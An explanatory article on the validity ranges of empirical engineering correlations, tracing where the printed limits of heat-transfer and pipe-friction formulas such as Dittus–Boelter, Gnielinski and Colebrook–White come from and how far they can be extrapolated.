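# Stated validity ranges of engineering correlations and design codes, and their use for models that check AI plans

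## What is a validity range, and why does a fitted formula need one?

Much of engineering design relies on empirical correlations, which are formulas that have not been fully derived from physical law and whose constants are fitted to measurements. Engineers often use them to estimate quantities such as how fast a pipe sheds heat or how many load cycles a weld will survive. An empirical correlation has a validity range, the stated set of conditions under which it may be used, such as a span of flow speeds or a family of shapes. Handbooks print the range beside the formula. Design codes, which are published and often legally binding rules for designing structures or equipment, include ranges in their clauses.

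Heat transfer is a good example of how these ideas relate, because many of its formulas are short and textbook writers are open about the formulas' limits.

### One simple fit

Lienhard and Lienhard (2024), in *A Heat Transfer Textbook*, set their students an exercise that builds a correlation out of almost nothing. Air at 27 °C flows over a blunt object 12 cm wide whose surface stays at 77 °C. At an air speed of 2 m/s the surface loses 646 watts per square metre, and at 18 m/s it loses 3,590. Dividing by the 50-degree temperature difference gives the heat transfer coefficient *h*, the heat flow per unit of area and per degree: 12.9 W/m²K at the low speed and 71.8 at the high one. If *h* follows a power law in the speed *u*, two measurements fix both constants:

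$$h \approx 7.5\,u^{0.78}$$

The values 7.5 and 0.78 come from the measurements alone, but *Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem* (2025) traces the power-law form to boundary-layer theory, which describes the thin layer of slowed fluid next to a surface. The paper also notes that each new shape and flow arrangement needs a new correlation, which makes developing correlations laborious.

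At 10 m/s the formula gives about 45 W/m²K. This is interpolation, an estimate at conditions within the span of the data. Extrapolation is the use of the formula at conditions the data do not cover. NIST's *Process Modeling*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, notes that anyone can evaluate a fitted function at any combination of inputs, measured or not, but that estimates outside the observed span "require caution". At zero speed, for example, the formula gives *h* = 0, so a hot object in still air would never cool. In fact the object warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries heat away. The formula must therefore go wrong somewhere below 2 m/s, but its algebra does not show where.

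Trends over time can also mislead when extended beyond the data. The University of Texas' *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* plots men's best times in the 100 m dash from 2001 to 2009. Extending the trend from before 2006 gives times for 2008 and 2009 that are noticeably slower than the sprinters ran, while extending the trend from 2008 to 2009 out to 2013 gives absurdly fast times.

Two measurements also can't show how well the formula fits. NIST describes a fitted model as a mathematical function plus a random error. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared misses. With two constants and two points there are no misses, so the scatter is unknown. NIST also shows that an analyst who can take ten measurements, and who knows that the true relationship is a straight line, estimates the slope most precisely by taking five at each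 end of the range. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the exercise uses a smaller version of this design, with one measurement at each end. But with no measurements in the middle, a bend there would go unnoticed. Interpolation is safer than extrapolation, but it still depends on the chosen form being right.

### Why engineers state ranges in dimensionless groups

The little formula above holds for one object size in one fluid. Testing every size in every fluid would take forever, and dimensional analysis offers a way round it. The coefficient *h* depends on the flow's speed, the object's size, and the fluid's density, viscosity, heat capacity and thermal conductivity. Counting *h* itself, that makes seven quantities in four independent units. The Buckingham pi-theorem, as Lienhard and Lienhard state it, allows a relation among *n* variables in a minimum of *m* dimensions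 to be rewritten as one among *n* − *m* independent dimensionless groups. Seven minus four leaves three:

- The Reynolds number, Re = *uD*/ν, with *D* the size and ν the viscosity divided by density, is the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in a flow. When it is low the fluid slides along in smooth layers (laminar flow). When it is high the flow breaks up into eddies (turbulent flow).
- The Prandtl number, Pr, is a property of the fluid alone and compares how fast momentum and heat diffuse through it. It is around 0.01 for liquid metals, 0.7 for air, 10 for cold water and 10,000 for some oils.
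- The Nusselt number, Nu = *hD*/*k*, with *k* the fluid's conductivity, is the heat transfer at a surface relative to pure conduction through the fluid.

The exercise has a third measurement. The same object, in water at 17 °C moving at 0.4 m/s, loses 131,000 W/m². With that, the constants of a general formula come out at roughly

$$\mathrm{Nu} \approx 0.037\,\mathrm{Re}^{0.78}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{0.35}$$

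and its range is Re from about 13,000 to 120,000 and Pr from 0.7 to 3.8. Any object of the same shape, at any size and in any fluid, falls under this one range if its two numbers do. The economy can be striking. In another of the textbook's exercises, air at 200 °C blows across a 3 cm pipe at 4 m/s. Pressurised water at the same temperature, creeping past the pipe at 1.6 cm/s, gives the same Nusselt number.

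Dimensionless groups can also mislead. The range "Pr from 0.7 to 3.8" sounds continuous, but it rests on data from two fluids, with nothing between them. Groups can share a variable, too, as Nu and the Rayleigh number (which replaces Re when buoyancy drives the flow) both contain the size of the object. Electronics Cooling's *There must be an ideal world* warns that when a shared quantity varies widely in the data sets, even randomly chosen values of *h* could produce an apparent correlation. Lienhard and Lienhard caution that errors usually look smaller on logarithmic plots than they are.

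### Drift and regime change

A fitted formula can gradually become less accurate outside the range of its data. Suppose the water measurement above read 9 percent too high, so that the true exponent on Pr was about 0.30 instead of 0.35. Between air and water the error would never exceed 9 percent, which many engineers would accept. For an oil with Pr = 10,000, the same formula would overstate the heat transfer by about 60 percent. The physics is the same for the oil, but the effect of the small error in the exponent grows as Pr moves further beyond the data.

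Building theory into a fitted formula can slow the growth of its error outside the range of its data. One of the textbook's formulas for flow across a cylinder was designed to take the form that theory requires when Pr is small. *On the Existence of Logarithmic Terms in the Drag Coefficient* (2020) reports something similar for spheres. The researchers ran a computer search for formulas on data at Pr of 0.7 and 7, then tested the results at 50 and 300. They conclude that supplying known physics substantially raises the probability of good extrapolation. That conclusion is fair, but good extrapolation is still not guaranteed, so these formulas still need a validity range.

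The other failure is worse because the mechanism behind the data is gone. This happens when the regime changes, a regime being a range of conditions in which one physical mechanism dominates. Osborne Reynolds showed such a change in the late nineteenth century by injecting ink into water flowing through a tube. Above a certain speed, the ink line broke into eddies and mixed into the whole stream. Pipe flow is always laminar below Re = 2,100. In laminar flow, Nu is 3.657 at any speed, provided the wall temperature is constant and the flow is far enough from the inlet. In turbulent flow, Nu increases with Re, as in the Dittus–Boelter formula that engineers use for pipes. Even careful measurements in laminar flow would not reveal this increase, because laminar flow has no eddies.

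The change from laminar to turbulent flow also doesn't always happen at the same Reynolds number. With reasonable care an experimenter can keep pipe flow laminar up to Re = 10,000, and with enormous care up to Re = 100,000. In an exercise by Lienhard and Lienhard, water runs at 0.8 m/s through a 1.5 cm tube in a very quiet laboratory and stays laminar until somebody switches on a noisy air compressor. The speed, tube and fluid stay the same, but the vibration makes the flow turbulent and *h* rises to 4,430 W/m²K, about thirty times the value for settled laminar flow.

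Where the behaviour shifts less abruptly, engineers often fit it in pieces. For flow across tubes in aligned rows, the textbook reprints fits by the Lithuanian researcher Žukauskas, each multiplied by the same correction for the fluid:

| Range of Re | Fitted function of Re |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.52 Re^0.5 |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | 0.27 Re^0.63 |
| above 200,000 | 0.033 Re^0.8 |

The top line gives 164 when extended to Re = 100,000, while the middle line, which was fitted to data from that region, gives 381. Even at Re = 1,000, where their ranges meet, the two lines disagree by about a quarter. The real heat flow does not jump there, so the step is an artifact of the fitting.

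Some limits come from theory rather than from the range of the measurements. *Scaling in thermal convection*, a theory of heat carried by buoyant fluid, sets a limit for its power laws near Re = 50, below which the large-scale flow no longer drives the interior to turbulence. It sets another at Nu = 1, where heat moves by diffusion alone. A reader who finds only a pair of numbers in a handbook can't tell whether a limit marks the edge of a regime or just the last test. Slightly beyond the last test, the formula may be only modestly off, but beyond the edge of a regime, a different phenomenon may take over.

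### What a full statement of range contains

Lienhard and Lienhard end their treatment of forced convection with a list of questions to ask about any correlation. They warn against using one beyond its dimensionless range: "It is generally never safe to make such extrapolations." Their questions, and the conditions they attach to their own formulas, suggest what a complete statement of a validity range would include.

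1. Numerical limits on every input, with the physical data behind them. If all the tests used air, the Prandtl dependence came from somewhere other than the tests, and the reader needs to know where.
2. The geometry and the boundary conditions. Bends, inlets and odd proportions all count. So does the way the surface is heated: in laminar pipe flow Nu is 3.657 for a wall at constant temperature and 4.364 for a wall with constant heat flow. Turbulent flows are less sensitive.
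3. The quantity predicted, and the recipe for the inputs. The tube-row fits give the average for a tube deep inside the bundle, and the front rows do worse. Their Reynolds number uses the fastest speed, in the gap between tubes. If the tubes sit two diameters apart, that is twice the approach speed, and an engineer who plugs in the approach speed gets an *h* about 35 percent too low on the middle line of the table.
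4. The scatter of the data around the curve, the number of points, and whether they came from one laboratory or several. A wide range does not promise even quality. Churchill and Bernstein's formula for a single cylinder covers all the available data, and it runs about 20 percent below most of them for Re between 40,000 and 400,000.
5. The conditions nobody thought to write down. Lienhard and Lienhard call them nuisance variables: surface roughness, fluid purity, wetting, vibration. On a flat plate the flow can start to turn turbulent at Re = 30,000 in a highly disturbed stream, while very careful laboratory work has delayed the change to 2.8 million.

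No author can complete the fifth item, because people record only the conditions they notice. Authors can still state what they left out on purpose. The dunking study omits two further ratios from its correlations, explaining that they are small in many common applications and hardly affect the result. This warns readers with uncommon applications that the ratios may matter for them.

Limits help only if someone checks them. Electronics Cooling's *Thermal Facts and Fairytales* describes an analysis of free convection (flow driven by buoyancy alone) from an object of very small diameter. The Rayleigh number was at least two orders of magnitude below the data behind the correlation, but the formula still gave a heat transfer coefficient of more than 5,000 W/m²K. For comparison, Lienhard and Lienhard calculate 2,791 W/m²K for water pumped through a 1 mm tube and call that rather large. A later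 review of the details found the mismatch.

### Why a safety factor does not replace a range

An error is conservative if it makes a design look less safe than it is, and non-conservative if it makes the design look safer. Whether an error is conservative depends on the use as well as the formula. If the cylinder formula predicts 20 percent too little heat transfer, the error is conservative for cooling a hot rod in a wind, because the rod will shed more heat than predicted. The same error is non-conservative for keeping a water pipe from freezing in that wind, because the pipe will also lose more heat than predicted.

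Designers guard against error with a safety factor, a margin added to what the calculation requires. It works well against scatter, because a designer can work out the necessary margin from the data. If measured heat transfer never falls more than 20 percent below the curve, 25 percent extra surface makes up for the largest shortfall. In the oil example, the formula overstated heat transfer by 60 percent, so an oil cooler with the same 25 percent extra surface would deliver a little under 80 percent of the heat flow it was built for. A factor of 1.6 would have been enough, but a designer would have had to know the oil's true behaviour already to choose it.

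For aligned tube rows in the middle range of the table, the textbook gives no correlation when the spacing across the flow is less than 0.7 times the spacing along it. Heat exchange there is "much less effective", and engineers avoid the arrangement. Using the formula anyway would overestimate a cooler's performance by an unknown amount.

A generous safety factor does absorb some extrapolation in practice, and many structures and machines presumably rely on that. But the designer chose the factor to cover other things, such as variable materials, imperfect workmanship or known scatter, so an extrapolation uses margin already meant for them. A model can also be wrong inside its range. Kaizer (2015) planted a non-conservative patch in a model of boiling in reactors, inside its application domain (the inputs for which the model is formally allowed, usually wider than the expected domain it will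 meet in service), and showed that the usual checks could miss it.

A design code often combines a fitted formula, a safety factor and a validity range in a single rule. A textbook reader can choose to ignore a limit, but a designer working under a code may be legally required to follow the rule. If the code's writers set the factor from the scatter in test results, those tests support it only for similar conditions. Outside the range, the designer can still apply the factor, but the tests are no longer evidence that it is large enough.

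## Where do the ranges printed beside heat-transfer and pipe-friction formulas come from?

Flow through a smooth, round, straight pipe is one of the most heavily measured cases in heat transfer, and engineers have been publishing formulas for it for about a century. Even here, only some validity ranges come from tests. Others come from the theory behind a formula, from the point where a neglected effect becomes small, or from another book, sometimes with a copying error.

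### Three formulas for one pipe

The best known of these formulas carries the names of Dittus and Boelter, two engineers at the University of California:

$$\mathrm{Nu} = 0.023\,\mathrm{Re}^{0.8}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{n}$$

The exponent *n* is 0.4 when the wall heats the fluid and 0.3 when it cools it, and Re and Nu both use the pipe's inside diameter. The Soviet researcher Petukhov later derived a formula with more theory in it:

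$$\mathrm{Nu} = \frac{(f/8)\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{Pr}}{1.07 + 12.7\sqrt{f/8}\,(\mathrm{Pr}^{2/3}-1)}$$

Here *f* is the friction factor, a dimensionless measure of pressure loss along the pipe. It appears in a heat-transfer formula because the eddies that drag on the wall also carry heat away from it. For smooth pipes, engineers often use *f* = (0.79 ln Re − 1.64)⁻².

In the 1970s Volker Gnielinski, a German engineer, adjusted Petukhov's formula so that it would also work at lower speeds:

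$$\mathrm{Nu} = \frac{(f/8)\,(\mathrm{Re}-1000)\,\mathrm{Pr}}{1 + 12.7\sqrt{f/8}\,(\mathrm{Pr}^{2/3}-1)}$$

He multiplied this by two corrections, one for short pipes and one for fluids whose properties change between the middle of the pipe and the wall.

Sources give different ranges for the same formula. *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow* (Meyer, Everts and colleagues, 2019) collects the commonly quoted ones. *A New Approach to Correlate Heat Transfer Data for Turbulent Flow* (Jaćimović and Genić, 2026) compares what Gnielinski himself wrote at different times. Teaching and reference materials also differ, including the course notes *Convection Heat Transfer* (2022), a summary sheet from Brigham Young University, and DSPE's *Forced convection configurations*, a table for precision engineers.

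| Formula | Where the range appears | Re | Pr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dittus–Boelter | Meyer and colleagues | 3,000 to 10⁶ | 0.7 to 120 |
| Dittus–Boelter | *Convection Heat Transfer* | above 2,300 | 0.7 to 160 |
| Dittus–Boelter | BYU | above 10,000 | 0.7 to 160 |
| Dittus–Boelter | DSPE | above 3,000 | 0.5 to 2,000 |
| Petukhov | Meyer and colleagues | 10,000 to 5×10⁶ | 0.5 to 2,000 |
| Gnielinski | his 1976 paper, in Jaćimović and Genić | 2,300 to 10⁶ | 0.5 to 500 |
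| Gnielinski | his 2013 paper, in Jaćimović and Genić | 4,000 to 10⁶ | |
| Gnielinski | Meyer and colleagues | 2,300 to 10⁶ | 0.6 to 10⁵ |
| Gnielinski | BYU | 3,000 to 5×10⁶ | 0.5 to 2,000 |

The lower limits matter most for small equipment and viscous fluids. For a liquid with Pr = 7, roughly water at room temperature, Dittus–Boelter gives Nu of about 30 at Re = 3,000, while Gnielinski gives about 22. Two of the Dittus–Boelter entries in the table allow the formula to be used at these values. Sizing a cooler with the higher number could make it too small.

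The stricter limit of 10,000 has a physical reason. Meyer and colleagues recount that the American engineer Colburn noticed measured heat transfer falling below the straight line of a power law between Re of 2,300 and 10,000. He couldn't find a suitable formula for that range, so he offered a chart instead. The limit of 2,300 is roughly where turbulence can begin, which doesn't establish whether a formula fitted to strongly turbulent flow works there.

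Gnielinski raised the lower limit of his formula for much the same reason. He first allowed its use from a Reynolds number of 2,300, then recommended it only from 4,000, with linear interpolation between the two. *Laminar and turbulence forced heat transfer convection correlations inside tubes. A review* (2024) lists a variant in which the interpolation extends to 10,000.

Limits on pipe length have a similar history. Dittus and Boelter left out a length term because the pipes behind their data were long compared with their diameters. Heat transfer is higher near the inlet, which by Gnielinski's correction raises the average by about 22 percent in a pipe ten diameters long and 7 percent in one sixty diameters long. Taborek (1964), in *Tubeside Heat Transfer to Liquids and Gases*, a report for an industrial research group, allowed designers to drop the length correction above sixty diameters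 and Re of 10,000. The BYU sheet lists the same two numbers as conditions of use. These limits mark where an omitted effect becomes small enough to ignore, and a designer who adds the missing term can go below them.

Some of the other disagreements look like copying errors. A fourth formula, by Sieder and Tate, has an upper Prandtl limit of 16,700 in the tables from BYU and DSPE but 17,600 in Meyer and colleagues, presumably because someone swapped two digits. DSPE gives Dittus–Boelter a very wide Prandtl range, 0.5 to 2,000, which other sources give for Petukhov or Gnielinski, so someone may have copied it from the wrong line of a table. The teaching site tec-science limits a formula for laminar flow over a flat plate to Re below 10,000 in its text and below 100,000 in the box beside the formula. None of these errors would show up in an ordinary design calculation, because the formula returns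 a plausible number either way.

### The equation that Dittus and Boelter did not write

Tracing a range to its data is even harder when the formula has changed since it was first published. Dittus and Boelter's 1930 report was about car radiators. Winterton (1998), in *Where did the Dittus and Boelter equation come from?*, found that the report's constants were 0.0243 for heating and 0.0265 for cooling. The familiar 0.023 most likely came from William McAdams, who wrote a standard American textbook on heat transmission. Using 0.023 instead lowers the predicted heat transfer by about 5 percent for heating and 13 percent for cooling.

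Williams (2011), in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, confirmed this and worked out where the number came from. McAdams's book had a formula for friction in smooth tubes, which can be written

$$f/4 = 0.046\,\mathrm{Re}^{-0.2}$$

The Reynolds analogy, which treats heat and momentum as carried by the same eddies, makes heat transfer proportional to half the friction factor. Halving 0.046 gives 0.023, and multiplying Re⁻⁰·² by Re gives Re⁰·⁸. The constant 0.023 therefore comes from measurements of pressure loss, although engineers usually describe the formula as a fit to heat-transfer data. E. C. Koo, a graduate student of McAdams, developed the friction formula.

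The formula's constant agrees well with heat measurements, and its link to friction gives it some support that a pure fit would lack. But no single set of tests has limits that could serve as the range of the modern equation. Meyer and colleagues could trace the heat measurements behind the 1930 version up to Re of about 51,000, though they couldn't obtain two of the sources. The upper limit they quote for the formula, 10⁶, is about twenty times higher.

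### How far the measurements reach

The whole family of formulas has the same gap between the data and the printed ranges. Meyer and colleagues listed the readily available experiments behind six well-known formulas, most of them from the 1920s and 1930s. The highest Reynolds number was 401,600, in tests with biphenyl, an organic liquid. The highest Prandtl number in turbulent flow was 276, for light motor oil. The printed ranges go up to a Reynolds number of 5×10⁶ and a Prandtl number of 10⁵, about 12 and 360 times the highest values in those experiments. Meyer and colleagues conclude that these limits came from extrapolation.

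The upper Prandtl limit has less data behind it than it appears to. In the database for turbulent and nearly turbulent flow, heated motor oil contributes two points, with Pr between 203 and 276. Their Re values, between 3,212 and 4,303, are well below the lower limit of 10,000 that the table above gives for Petukhov's formula. The original experimenters had tested the oil at Pr up to 782, but in laminar flow. Tests on butyl alcohol reached a Pr of nearly 900, but only about 35 in runs with Re above 4,000. A thick liquid needs a great deal of pressure to move fast, so experimenters ran their thickest liquids slowly.

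The printed range gives separate intervals for Re and Pr, but the tests here did not cover high values of both together. The tests at the highest Re used fluids with Pr of about 4 to 6, and the tests at high Pr were run at low Re. A designer using a thick oil at high Re could therefore be inside both intervals but far from any measurement.

Jaćimović and Genić assembled a somewhat different database of 1,025 runs, drawn partly from a 1961 Caltech thesis. It extends to Re of 522,000 and Pr of 414, so the ceilings in the earlier survey were a little too low. But the corner where Re and Pr are both high is still empty. The highest Pr falls to 340 among runs above Re = 4,000, and to 185 among those above Re = 10,000.

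Even within the range of their data, the formulas are less exact than they look. Across 915 runs above Re = 4,000, Jaćimović and Genić found a root-mean-square error of 21.8 percent for Gnielinski's formula, which many engineers regard as one of the best. Part of that scatter comes from the old measurements, which were published when journals didn't require experimenters to state their uncertainty. To get cleaner data, Meyer and colleagues ran 1,180 tests in Pretoria, using water and water containing carbon nanotubes in tubes 4 to 19 mm wide. Gnielinski's formula differed from these measurements by 8 percent on average, and Dittus–Boelter by 14 percent.

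They also compared the formulas with one another at Pr of 0.7, 7 and 70. The formulas agreed to within 20 percent for Re between about 10,000 and 47,000, but differed by as much as 60 percent outside that range. This pattern is to be expected, because the formulas were largely based on the same old experiments. Their agreement in the middle range is therefore only weak evidence that they are correct, and where they disagree there is little data to show which is right.

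### Why a power law works only near its calibration point

Theory can give some information about the region that has no data. *The effective Reynolds exponent of turbulent pipe heat transfer* (Otić and Ertunç, 2026) starts from the Lyon integral, which is exact for settled turbulent flow in a pipe when the fluid's properties don't vary. Evaluating it requires knowing how strongly the eddies mix the fluid at each distance from the wall. Otić and Ertunç took this from measurements and theory of the flow's velocity, and fitted nothing to heat-transfer data.

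Their result has a simple structure. Heat leaving the wall first crosses a thin layer where it moves mainly by conduction, then a wider region where eddies carry it. The resistance of the wider region grows with the logarithm of the flow's speed. A second logarithm enters through friction, which falls slowly as Re rises. With two logarithms in it, Nu can't be an exact power of Re. One can still ask what power fits best at a given point, which is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes:

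$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\partial \ln \mathrm{Nu}}{\partial \ln \mathrm{Re}}$$

This effective exponent ranges from 0.72 to 0.89 for Re from 10⁴ to 10⁶ and Pr from 0.7 to 14. As Re increases from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the exponent rises from 0.72 to 0.83 for air-like gases and from 0.81 to 0.88 for Pr = 7. The Dittus–Boelter exponent of 0.8 is right only along one line within these ranges, which passes through Re of about 170,000 at Pr = 0.7 and 13,000 at Pr = 3.

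A power law with a fixed exponent is thus close to a tangent, a straight line that touches a curve at one point and leaves it on both sides. For Pr = 7 the departure looks like this, with the last column worked out from the ratios that Otić and Ertunç report:

| Re | Dittus–Boelter | Petukhov | Gnielinski | Otić and Ertunç |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 79 | 86 | 79 | 89 |
| 10⁵ | 501 | 589 | 599 | 614 |
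| 10⁶ | 3,160 | 4,320 | 4,440 | 4,530 |

The Dittus–Boelter and Gnielinski formulas agree at Re = 10⁴. At 10⁵, Dittus–Boelter gives a value 16 percent lower, a difference a designer could hardly notice against the scatter in the old data. At 10⁶, which some tables print as the upper limit for Dittus–Boelter, its value is 29 percent lower.

That shortfall is conservative for a cooler, but for gases Dittus–Boelter can overpredict. At Pr of about 0.7 and Re of 200,000, it gives 12 percent more than the calculation. A check against the printed range would not catch either error.

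The exponent and the constant in front of it are also tied together. If a power law *C* Reⁿ has to pass through the true curve at some calibration value Re₀, then choosing a steeper line forces a smaller *C*:

$$\frac{d \ln C}{dn} = -\ln \mathrm{Re}_0$$

This means that nobody can correct an old formula by changing its exponent alone. The relation also offers a way to estimate where a formula was calibrated when no range is given. Bishop and colleagues fitted a formula of the same kind to water above its critical pressure, where liquid and vapour are no longer distinct, and got *C* = 0.0069 and *n* = 0.90. Comparing that pair with 0.023 and 0.8 gives Re₀ of about 170,000, which lies within the range of their experiments. Otić and Ertunç present this, along with a similar case, as a test of their relation. It is a mild test, because the calculation finds the point where two lines cross, and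 two decent fits to similar flows will usually cross somewhere in the region that both describe.

The stronger evidence is a comparison with direct numerical simulations, which compute the eddies themselves. At Pr = 1 the simulated exponents rise from 0.76 to about 0.80 between Re of 5,300 and 285,000, within 0.03 of the prediction. The exponent falls slightly at the last step, and the researchers leave open whether it keeps rising at higher Re. The predicted values of Nu are 4.5 to 11 percent below those simulations but within 3.6 percent of another set. No heat-transfer measurement from these databases confirms the column of figures at Re = 10⁶, so it is still a prediction. It is supported by the theory's agreement with Gnielinski's formula, to within about 4 percent from Re = 10⁵ upwards, without any fitting to heat data.

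That is also the best defence of the wide ranges printed for the Petukhov and Gnielinski formulas, which contain the same logarithms. In *Heat Transfer Correlations for Intube Turbulent Flow of Liquids and Gases*, Ganguli (1964, revised 1981) found a formula of the Dittus–Boelter type adequate for most design cases, but judged that one of Petukhov's type "can be extended to extreme ranges with more confidence". Here the range reflects a degree of trust in the form of the equation.

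The drift matters more in some equipment than in others. Over a factor of three in Re, the Dittus–Boelter line departs from the curve by only about 1 percent. But when water or carbon dioxide is heated above its critical pressure, its viscosity falls so sharply that Re can change severalfold between the two ends of one tube. A formula may be close to its calibration point at the inlet and well away from it at the outlet. This concerns reactor designers in particular, because the Dittus–Boelter form is still the default in many of the computer programs that they use for flows without boiling. (Boiling has models and limits of its own.)

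### Friction, from Blasius to the Moody chart

Petukhov's and Gnielinski's formulas need a value for the friction factor, and every formula for friction has a range too. The pressure lost along a length *L* of pipe of diameter *D* is

$$\Delta p = f\,\frac{L}{D}\,\frac{\rho u^2}{2}$$

where ρ is the fluid's density and *u* its average speed. Engineers call this the Darcy–Weisbach formula. The German engineer Blasius fitted the first successful rule for *f* in smooth pipes, in the 1910s:

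$$f = 0.316\,\mathrm{Re}^{-1/4}$$

Meyer and colleagues give its range as Re from 4,000 to 100,000. Their own pressure measurements went to about 220,000, and all of them fell within 5 percent of it, so a modest step past the printed limit did no harm. Two decades after Blasius, Ludwig Prandtl derived a different form from the way speed varies near a wall, and set its constants with the help of measurements by his colleague Johann Nikuradse:

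$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{f}} = 2.0\,\log_{10}\!\left(\mathrm{Re}\sqrt{f}\right) - 0.8$$

The two agree closely over the range that Blasius had data for, and then separate:

| Re | Blasius | Prandtl |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.0316 | 0.0309 |
| 10⁵ | 0.0178 | 0.0180 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0100 | 0.0116 |
| 10⁷ | 0.0056 | 0.0081 |

At Re = 10⁷, which large water mains and gas pipelines can reach, the Blasius formula gives 31 percent less friction than Prandtl's, so an engineer relying on it could choose a pump that is too small. As with the heat-transfer formulas, the power law fits well over a limited range, beyond which the logarithmic law still holds.

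Because heat formulas contain friction formulas, their ranges nest. If a designer puts Blasius into Gnielinski's equation at Re = 10⁶ and Pr = 7, the Nusselt number drops from 4,440 to about 3,980, although Gnielinski's own limits permit the calculation. The newer formula that Meyer and colleagues fitted to their 1,180 tests has the Blasius expression built in:

$$\mathrm{Nu} = 0.018\,\mathrm{Re}^{-0.25}(\mathrm{Re}-500)^{1.07}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{0.42}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Pr}}{\mathrm{Pr}_w}\right)^{0.11}$$

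with Pr<sub>w</sub> the Prandtl number at the wall. It matches 95 percent of their own data to within 10 percent, and they judge it suitable for "very high Reynolds numbers" on the strength of the biphenyl tests, where its average error was 13 percent. Carried on to 10⁶ for Pr = 7, it gives about 3,400, nearly a quarter below Gnielinski. With a logarithmic friction law in place of Blasius it gives about 4,000. More than half of the shortfall is therefore Blasius's, and better heat measurements at moderate speeds could not have removed it.

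Real pipes are also rough. Cyril Colebrook and Cedric White, working in London in the 1930s, joined Prandtl's smooth-pipe law to a second law for very rough pipes, in which friction depends on the roughness alone:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{f}} = -2\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3.7D} + \frac{2.51}{\mathrm{Re}\sqrt{f}}\right)$$

Here ε is the roughness height. With ε = 0 the equation reduces to Prandtl's law. Between the two laws it is an interpolation that fits commercial pipes reasonably well. In 1944 the American engineer Lewis Moody plotted it as a chart, with Re along the bottom up to 10⁸ and one curve for each degree of roughness. Generations of engineers have read friction factors off it. Nikuradse's smooth-pipe measurements stopped at Re of about 3.2 million, so the smooth-pipe curve beyond that point was an extrapolation when Moody drew it, though the chart shows it no differently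 from the rest.

The Colebrook–White equation has the friction factor *f* on both sides, so solving it takes repeated trials. *Review of new flow friction equations* (2020) surveys approximations that give *f* directly. They are usually judged by how closely they reproduce Colebrook–White. This is a fair test of an approximation, but one that matches Colebrook–White to within 0.01 percent is still no closer to a real pipe than Colebrook–White is. Frank White's textbook *Fluid Mechanics* puts the accuracy of the Moody chart, which plots Colebrook–White for turbulent flow, at about 15 percent.

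Whether a tube counts as "smooth" in a stated range depends partly on the flow speed. Jaćimović and Genić treat a tube as smooth when its relative roughness, times Re, times √(*f*/8), is below 5. The roughest of the Pretoria tubes had a relative roughness of about 0.000035. At Re = 220,000 the product is about 0.3, so the tube is smooth by a wide margin. At Re = 10⁷ the product for the same tube is about 11, and Colebrook–White gives roughly a quarter more friction than the smooth law.

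### Testing the extrapolation

Unlike heat-transfer formulas, pipe-friction formulas were eventually tested well beyond the range of the original experiments. In the Princeton Superpipe, a closed loop, a fan drives air at up to nearly 190 times atmospheric pressure through a polished pipe 129 mm in diameter. Compressing air makes it much denser but hardly more viscous, so Re becomes very large at ordinary speeds. *Mean-flow scaling of turbulent pipe flow* (Zagarola and Smits, 1998) reports results for Re from 31,000 to 35 million, more than ten times Nikuradse's limit.

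Prandtl's law held up well, but McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005) concluded in *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow* that the law's constants were accurate only over a limited range and unsuitable for extrapolation. They proposed 1.930 in place of 2.0 and 0.537 in place of 0.8, which match the data at high Re to within half a percent. At Re = 10⁷ the new constants give *f* = 0.0083, compared with Prandtl's 0.0081. At Re = 3.5 × 10⁷ the difference is about 3 percent.

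Other studies only partly agree with these numbers. A much smaller apparatus in Oregon, which used liquid helium and several gases, agreed closely with Princeton. Furuichi and colleagues (2015), in *Friction factor and mean velocity profile for pipe flow at high Reynolds numbers*, found less friction than Princeton had at high Re. They used a large water facility at Japan's national metrology institute, where the flow rate is known very accurately. The computer simulations used by Otić and Ertunç also suggest lower friction. They give a friction factor about 2 percent below Prandtl's at Re = 285,000, and if their trend continued it would reach 0.0078 at 10⁷. Perry, Hafez and Chong (2001), in *A possible reinterpretation of the Princeton superpipe data*, had already suggested that slight roughness might have affected the Superpipe at the top of its range, but the Princeton group disputed this.

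The estimates at 10⁷ run from 0.0078 to 0.0083. This spread of about 6 percent matters to physicists because it bears on whether one constant describes turbulence near all walls, but it is small for someone choosing a pump. The Blasius formula, extended the same distance, is off by around 30 percent. A formula with the right structure was off by a few percent after a tenfold extrapolation, which supports the idea behind the wide ranges of Petukhov and Gnielinski. It doesn't prove those ranges correct, because a heat-transfer formula also depends on Pr, and no comparable facility has tested heat transfer at high Re and high Pr together. Some printed ranges still extend beyond the data. One recent smooth-pipe formula that Meyer and colleagues list has an upper limit of 10⁸, nearly three times the highest value reached at Princeton.

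### A formula with no viscosity in it

Waterworks engineers have long preferred a simpler rule, which Allen Hazen and Gardner Williams published in the United States in the early 1900s. In metric units it reads

$$u = 0.849\,C\,R^{0.63}\,S^{0.54}$$

where *R* is a quarter of the diameter for a full pipe, *S* is the head lost per metre of pipe (the pressure loss expressed as a height of water), and *C* is a number that describes the pipe's condition, about 150 for smooth plastic and 100 or less for old iron. There is no Reynolds number and no viscosity. The rule contains the viscosity of cool water all the same, hidden in the constants, and so nobody can carry it to another fluid by matching dimensionless groups. Handbooks commonly restrict it to water at ordinary temperatures, in pipes wider than about 50 mm, at speeds up to about 3 m/s.

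Hazen–Williams works well within those limits. For water at 20 °C moving at 2 m/s through a smooth 50 mm pipe, the formula with *C* = 150 is equivalent to a friction factor of 0.0186, and Prandtl's law gives 0.0180. For a liquid twenty times as viscous in the same pipe at the same speed, Re falls from about 100,000 to 5,000 and Prandtl's law gives 0.037, but Hazen–Williams still gives 0.0186, which is half the true friction factor.

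The limit on speed in Hazen–Williams comes from its exponents, which make the friction factor fall in proportion to *u*⁻⁰·¹⁵ as the speed *u* rises. In a rough pipe at high speed, the actual friction factor hardly falls, so an engineer who fits *C* to such a pipe at 2 m/s and uses it at 8 m/s will calculate about 19 percent too little friction.

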